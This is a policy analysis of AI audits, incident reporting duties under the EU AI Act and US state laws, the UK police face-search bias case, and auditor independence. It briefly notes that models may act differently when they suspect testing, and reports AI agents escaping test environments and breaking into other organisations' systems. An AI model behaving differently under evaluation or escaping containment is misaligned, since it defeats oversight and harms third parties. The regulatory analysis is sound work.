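A model that suspects it is being tested may act as it would have anyway, but it may also behave differently in real use, which makes good results harder to interpret. If the model can tell tests from real use, running 3,000 tests instead of 300 would not help.

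The problem affects voluntary tests by a government institute and compulsory tests by a notified body equally, because legal powers do not make a test more realistic. Reviewers can partly avoid it by examining records of what a model did in real work. METR and Anthropic's own staff have access to such records, but a notified body that assesses a new product before release has none.

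## How do findings reach the authorities that can act on them?

In September 2024, Britain's police chiefs learned that the software behind their national face searches was more likely to suggest the wrong person if the suspect was Black, a woman, or aged 40 or under. The ICO, which regulates how the police use personal data, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. British data protection law imposes no general duty to report this kind of fault. The EU and some American states do require certain reports, but mostly from the company at fault, and only once it knows something has gone wrong.

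### The bias in the Police National Database

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share intelligence. It includes about 19 million custody photographs, which officers search using Cognitec's retrospective facial recognition software. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test in winter 2023 with the police's chief scientific adviser and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), alongside plans for many more facial recognition searches. The National Physical Laboratory, which later tested Essex's live system, carried out the work.

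The laboratory measured how often the software suggests someone when the right person is not in the database. At one setting, this happened in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

At the setting the police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. The Home Office's summary includes this figure but not the error rates for each group. On group differences, the summary includes only a statement that the software wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". The rates, which differed by a factor of more than 100, appear only in the laboratory's full report.

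#### Who knew, and when

The dates come from the ICO, from documents described in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey), and from a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office agrees contracts for the test |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
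| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learn of it |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report to the Home Office |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the results |

The NPCC initially responded to the finding by ordering a higher threshold for suggesting a match. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month.

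The 56% and 14% figures both count right and wrong suggestions together, so the fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. To find out, someone would have had to check the matches that disappeared. The ICO could have asked for that check, but it did not know about the bias, so the decision rested with the organisations that wanted the leads. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using after the results came out.

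At 25,000 searches a month, the police would have run about 350,000 in the 14 months before the ICO found out. The NPCC's documents record no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

Hanson told Parliament that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. The briefing came only days before publication, about seven months after the final report. The ICO said it was disappointed not to have heard earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It had begun auditing police facial recognition that August.

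The organisations involved had no obvious legal reason to tell the ICO. Police forces must report a personal data breach to the ICO, normally within 72 hours, but a breach means a security failure, such as a leak or the loss of files. An algorithm can make more mistakes with Black faces without any security failure. Public bodies also have a legal duty to consider equality, but this does not require them to send their test results to the ICO.

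Other overseers also learned of the failures only from the published report. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that representatives of the police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, complained that people had known about the failures without telling the communities affected.

#### What has happened since

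The ICO asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" on 5 December 2025. In March 2026, the ICO said it was in "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office about the bias and its wider implications. The ICO addressed its 107 recommendations on facial recognition to police forces, which can improve their own training and checks, but the Home Office chooses the national algorithm.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests at suitable settings. It planned to try the new algorithm in police work in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. When the inspectors reported in November 2026, they still found bias in the algorithm, according to Bot Mutiny. That was more than two years after police chiefs first learned of the bias.

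The government now plans a law on police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes an independent oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. These powers would help only if the body is told about faults. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had already suggested that the Home Office consider how to keep regulators promptly informed of research and known risks of bias. Without a duty on others to share test results with it, the new body could be in the ICO's position.

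### The legal channels

The main reporting duties differ in who must report and how quickly. The duties in the first four rows of the table cover high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, so they will have no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Who reports | To whom | What triggers the report | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | The authority that supervises it; other notified bodies also hear about refusals and withdrawals | It issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate | None specified | The EU database shows certificates, but not refusals |
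| Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority and any notified body involved | It learns that the system presents a risk | Immediately | No duty to publish |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | A serious incident | 15 days; shorter for the gravest cases | No duty to publish |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider and market surveillance authority | A risk or a serious incident | Without undue delay for a risk; immediately for an incident | No duty to publish |
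| Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No duty to publish |
| Very large platform under the Digital Services Act | The Commission and a national regulator | The yearly audit is complete | Without undue delay | Yes, within three months, without confidential details |
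| Employer in New York City | The public | It wants to use an automated hiring tool | Before use | Yes, a summary |
| Frontier developer in California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| Frontier developer in Illinois | The public | The yearly independent audit | Every year | Yes, under rules set by the law |

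#### High-risk systems in the EU

A notified body that refuses a certificate for the stadium's facial recognition system must tell the other notified bodies. This makes it harder for the provider to take the same system to a more lenient assessor. The notified body must also tell its notifying authority, which designates and supervises notified bodies. But only a market surveillance authority can order a product off the market, and Article 45 of the AI Act does not require the notified body to inform it. Where the two authorities are separate organisations, the notifying authority has to pass the finding on.

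A provider that finds its own system breaking the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. Under Article 20, it has to tell the market surveillance authority only if the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider is the first to judge whether there is such a risk. If the maker of the CV-ranking tool discovers that it marks down women with career gaps, the maker should report this as a risk to a fundamental right, but it can fix an error in its paperwork without telling any authority.

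Serious incidents have firmer deadlines. In the original text of the Act, reproduced by AGORA, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

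Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted infrastructure or involved a breach that harms people across several EU countries. The provider has to report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

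These deadlines work better for accidents than for discrimination. If an AI-controlled machine injures a worker, the employer knows at once. If the ranking tool places a woman 300th out of 400, she has no way to tell that a man with the same CV would have come 15th. Such discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants, so a provider that never makes the comparison may never become aware of an incident, in which case the 15-day period never begins.

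Deployers must also watch for problems. If a stadium's staff have reason to believe that the cameras put people's rights at risk, Article 26 requires the stadium to stop using them and inform both the provider and the market surveillance authority. A police force in the EU would have the same duty, although it could withhold sensitive operational data. Under this rule, police chiefs who received results like those for the Police National Database could not have returned to the old threshold without reporting the results.

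#### The most capable general-purpose models

General-purpose models can do many different tasks and form the basis of many other products. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Article 55 already requires these developers to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents without "undue delay", as Article 55 requires. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that decline must still comply with Article 55. Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise updates at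 least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Signatories also give the AI Office a safety report on each of these models when they release it. The safety report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a company and its evaluator can sign terms that keep the evaluator's report out.

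#### Platforms, employers and American developers

A platform audited under the Digital Services Act must send the full report to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based. It can remove confidential material only from the public version. The authorities therefore receive the auditor's negative opinions without having to search for them.

New York City requires employers to publish their bias audits but not to file them with the city, so officials have to look for them one website at a time, as researchers did.

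California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while letting government bodies check their claims. It adds that the state still needs to ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

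Under California's law, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and copied its files might not meet this definition. The largest developers must also send a state office regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default. These summaries give the state some information about models that companies have not released.

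The yearly audit in Illinois adds an outsider's findings, whereas California's office mostly receives what developers have found out about themselves.

### What a voluntary review lacks

The duties in the table don't apply to a consultant or researcher whom a company invites to examine its system. Suppose a consultancy tests the CV-ranking tool and finds the fault with career gaps. Its contract will typically make the results confidential to the client. If the consultancy sent them to the ICO, the client could sue for breach of contract and would probably never hire it again.

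The client's own duties may still apply. Once the high-risk rules take effect, Article 20 would require the tool's provider to act on the consultancy's finding, because the duty depends on what the provider has reason to believe, whatever the source. A non-binding review can therefore trigger a legal duty. This is useful, but it also gives a careless provider a reason not to commission the review.

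The findings of a consensual ICO audit don't have to be passed on, because the ICO is the authority that can act on them. Other voluntary reviews have three partial substitutes for a duty to report.

#### Publication

A reviewer who keeps the right to publish can inform every authority at once. METR, for example, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic and disclose that the company redacted evidence. The reviewer and the company have to agree on these rights before the review starts, since a company that has just received bad findings has little reason to grant them.

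Publication is slow when the organisation under review controls the timing. The Home Office released the database results eight months after it received the final report, the same day it opened its consultation on a new facial recognition law.

#### Whistleblowing

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The rules cover employees, contractors and contractors' staff, and a confidentiality clause can't remove the protection. An employee of a consultancy reviewing an AI system could therefore take a finding to an authority, provided it concerned a breach of AI Act rules already in force.

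California's SB 53 protects only those employees of a developer who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An outside assessor in the state would have to look to other laws for protection. Even with legal protection, a person who reports findings must be willing to risk their career.

#### Regulators' powers to demand information

The ICO can also order an organisation to hand over information, and market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and training data. A confidentiality agreement between a company and its assessor normally can't override such an order.

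To use these powers, a regulator has to know what to ask for. The ICO had them throughout the 14 months in which police chiefs knew about the bias. Routinely asking in every audit for all tests of the system that anyone had carried out or commissioned might have revealed the database results. The ICO would have had to ask the Home Office or the NPCC, because an individual force may not have had the laboratory's report.

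### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

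When OpenAI made its disclosure, the Commission could not yet force either company to explain itself. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, wherever the company is based.

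Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as recounted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

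On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

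#### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission cannot act on them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release.

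People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If Article 2(8) exempted everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect.

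The answer may also depend on which models escaped. The exemption covers activity before release, so the company would find it much harder to invoke for a model it was already selling in the EU.

An agent that breaks out of a laboratory by accident does not fit the Act's definition of "testing in real world conditions" well. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory. Article 2(8) does not exempt this testing, so someone could still argue that the exemption does not cover the agents because they reached the real world.

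If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Commission will depend on developers to volunteer what happens in their tests, or on victims to complain. Hugging Face, for example, could have reported the incident itself. But if an agent escaped and did no visible damage, there would be nobody outside the company to report it.

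## Does making a review binding make it better?

A legal duty can force unwilling organisations to undergo a review and repair the faults it finds, but it doesn't make the review more thorough. Thoroughness depends on the criteria, the reviewer's access and who chooses the reviewer.

*Position* (2026), a paper on whether outsiders can verify AI companies' safety claims, describes a binding law that gives outsiders less to check than a voluntary tool does. Developers can comply with the law, California's SB 53, by submitting reports about themselves. The tool, Singapore's AI Verify, is a set of software tests and questions whose results an outsider can review and reproduce. The two deal with different risks, so neither could replace the other.

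### The case for voluntary review

Voluntary reviews can start early. The ICO finished its audits of recruitment tools in May 2024, three and a half years before the EU's conformity assessments begin, and it didn't need a harmonised standard first. Their scope can also change as new risks appear. METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models without waiting for a legislature to decide whether such models needed auditing.

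Voluntary reviews are often cheaper too. An ICO audit costs the company only staff time, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts even its most basic audit of a frontier developer at $300,000 or more. However, part of the saving comes from examining less, as when a review consists of a week of interviews and nobody tests the software.

Industry groups make most of these arguments. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outside assessors. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed an early draft of California's SB 813 because developers could face technically incompatible "best practices" in different states. In a letter about another bill, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups said the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and had no standard procedures or rules of conduct for auditors. Both objections appear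 in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that draft.

These groups represent companies that would have to pay for the audits, and auditors are scarce partly because nobody has to hire them. But observers outside the industry describe similar problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's difficulties.

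### Are organisations more open when they volunteer?

Supporters of voluntary review also expect people to speak more freely when an admission can't be used against them. American aviation is a good test of this, because it has had a protected reporting scheme for 50 years.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

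The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing information from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports.

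People report more when they are protected, but that protection comes from binding rules and a neutral recipient. A consensual audit by the ICO has neither, because the ICO can take enforcement action over what it finds. In this respect, it is more like the FAA's first scheme than NASA's.

Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A report to NASA could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a report about an AI agent escaping from a leading laboratory could come from only a handful of companies. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while the maker of a hiring tool suffers little when the tool rejects the wrong person. The lesson from aviation therefore applies better to individual employees who report near misses than to companies deciding what to show an auditor.

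The evidence from reviews of AI systems is mixed. Employers who spoke voluntarily to the ICO revealed enough for it to conclude that many probably let software make decisions alone. But the Home Office, which was in regular contact with the ICO, didn't tell it about the racial bias in the national face-search software until days before publishing the results.

Aviation also keeps formal checks alongside voluntary reporting. The FAA certifies aircraft, and the government investigates crashes. NASA warns that the reports it collects can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to submit them.

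### The case for a legal duty

A legal duty to undergo review covers organisations that would refuse a voluntary one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without required outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. An authority that relies on a company's own reports will mostly learn of failures that are too large to hide.

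Some of the companies under review now support making outside review a legal requirement. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become mandatory eventually, but wanted to develop the standards through trial and error first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of models above a threshold of computing power. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. OpenAI told California in September that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, according to CIO Dive.

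Large developers can afford such audits more easily than small competitors, so their support is partly self-interested. But a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, and it would also exempt the CV-ranking tool.

Fixed rules also make results easier to compare. The Illinois bill, as legislators passed it in May 2026, covers developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Every audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. A reader could compare two such reports, which isn't possible with METR's review of one company and a consultancy's confidential report on another.

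The third argument concerns repairs. Organisations accept nearly all of the ICO's recommendations, but in its earlier police audits, more than half of the urgent recommendations were unfinished at follow-up. A duty to repair by a set date would let an authority act when repairs are late. A duty only to undergo an audit, like the one in New York's hiring law, doesn't give it that power.

#### Can a mandate come before the standards?

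The best reply to these arguments is that a law can lock in the wrong test. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of California, Ziosi et al. describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, wanted to avoid the problem by keeping technical requirements out of the statute and having a standing body update them.

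By July 2026, California's legislators had put an audit requirement into at least seven AI bills, but none had become law with the requirement still in it. SB 53, for example, passed without the yearly audit that an early version required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor signed in September, start to supply those rules. The state has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. The draft gave this task to a seven-member commission, but the Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission could not have enough expertise. The final law gives the task to an existing state agency, which must consult working groups.

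### Do formal audits turn into paperwork?

"Audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a system look safer or fairer than it is, can happen in voluntary reviews too. A legal mandate could make it worse, because it would require companies to buy an audit even if they want only the certificate.

New York's audit law provides some evidence for this, since employers could comply using audits that left out most applicants or used randomly generated scores. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

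An experiment on pollution suggests that the design of an audit matters more than whether it is compulsory. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to undergo environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers then changed three things:

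- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The audits were compulsory in both groups, so the improvement came from the new rules.

The experiment changed the three things together, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI system, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney against a numerical limit. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and two honest auditors could disagree about what that means.

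### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

None of the AI laws described here includes all of Gujarat's changes. California's SB 813 lets a designated auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also says that payment should not depend on the result for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It adds that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that the evaluators should have full editorial control.

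A ban on payment by results doesn't remove the incentive to please. Suppose an assessor earns $500,000 a year from one developer, which renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report but only 50% of the time after a critical one. A critical report then reduces the assessor's expected income for the next year by:

$$(0.9 - 0.5) \times \$500{,}000 = \$200{,}000$$

Many assessors are small, which makes them more vulnerable to this pressure, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

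Refusing payment helps, but an unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's separate independence guidelines for not addressing future access. The guidelines also overlook pending job offers and recent employment at the company, and let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report after receiving a job offer. The example is not evidence that a real evaluator has changed a result.

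Several proposals aim to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic's framework for regulation suggests funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund, so that none depends on a single developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

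American law introduced compulsory audits of public companies in the 1930s, but Congress created that board only in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. A mandate can therefore last for decades without adequate supervision of the auditors. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, uses this history in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* to argue for shared standards and certification in AI.

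### Should an audit protect a company in court?

Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for review, but too much of it could leave injured people without a remedy. An early version of SB 813 offered strong protection. According to BillTrack50's summary, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That person would have had to challenge the certificate without the auditor's access to the model.

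The enacted law drops the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore use a thorough audit in its defence, and the other side can point out what the audit missed. This seems a better balance, although it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes narrower protection for people who audit or do safety research in good faith. A tester who tries to break a model's safeguards, for example, may be violating the model's terms of use. The protection would depend on whether the people doing this work followed established good practice.

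### Supervised trials in the EU

The AI Act combines voluntary and formal review in its regulatory sandboxes. A company applies to test an innovative AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed on. The original Act, as copied in AGORA, allows testing in real-world conditions where appropriate.

Under Article 57, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the authority then writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons learned. The company can use it as evidence of compliance. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The report doesn't replace the assessment, and the public sees it only if the company and the authority both agree.

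Like aviation's reporting scheme, the sandbox also protects companies that cooperate. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for breaches during the trial, though it still has to compensate anyone it harms. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce.

Sandboxes are for systems that are not yet on the market, so they do little for tools already in use. The maker of the CV-ranking tool could enter a redesigned version in a sandbox. But because hiring tools follow internal control, no notified body would read the exit report. The report would mainly help if a market surveillance authority later investigated the tool.

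Britain's consensual audits, backed by the threat of an assessment notice, work better for existing systems, as long as companies believe the threat.

### What Carnegie and CDT recommend

The Carnegie study supports California's approach but calls SB 53 a first step. Besides fuller reporting of serious incidents, it wants the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would be a hard case for any fixed audit schedule, since a yearly audit could miss several generations of models. (One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

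CDT (2025) focuses more on matching the review to its purpose, advising policymakers to decide what they want an assessment to achieve before choosing how independent and specific it should be. Specific audits can motivate action, but they shouldn't displace broader inquiry. New York's impact ratios illustrate the danger, because they are specific enough to compare but don't cover age or disability. CDT also wants auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

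Both organisations consider the current voluntary arrangements incomplete. Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that California's new laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

### Which review should the CV-ranking tool have?

The maker should commission an outside test for the career-gap fault now, without waiting for the AI Act. The contract should let the tester publish the conclusions and name the version tested. It should also say when the results expire, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for all audit findings. For this tool, they should expire when the maker replaces the model that scores CVs.

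That test would not show what recruiters do with the scores, so at least one large customer should let the tester see how far down the list its recruiters read. An ICO audit by consent would add a check on personal data and human review at little cost. Customers in New York already need a yearly bias audit, so they could ask the auditor to report who appears in the top 20 as well as the required ratios.

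From December 2027, the EU will also require a new tool of this kind to pass internal control, a procedure in which the maker judges its own work. The outside test may therefore be the only evidence in the file that the company didn't produce.

Some events should lead to a stricter review or to enforcement:

| What happens | What should follow |
|---|---|
| The maker replaces the scoring model | A repeat of the outside test before customers switch, and a new conformity assessment in the EU if the change is substantial |
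| An employer starts rejecting applicants whose CVs nobody has read | A review of that employer's hiring process, including its safeguards for automated decisions |
| The maker withholds test data from the ICO or refuses an audit despite serious complaints | An assessment notice |
| The maker accepts a recommendation but misses the deadline for an urgent repair | A retest by someone else, then an enforcement notice if the fault breaks data protection law |
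| A retest confirms that the tool marks down women with career gaps | An order to correct the tool or stop using it, from whichever authority has the power |

In the last case, another audit would only delay the repair.

This plan has a gap in the EU, because the AI Act may never require a conformity assessment of a version of an AI system that private employers were buying before December 2027. An employer in Paris could still refuse to renew its contract unless the maker pays for a yearly retest by a tester the employer chooses.
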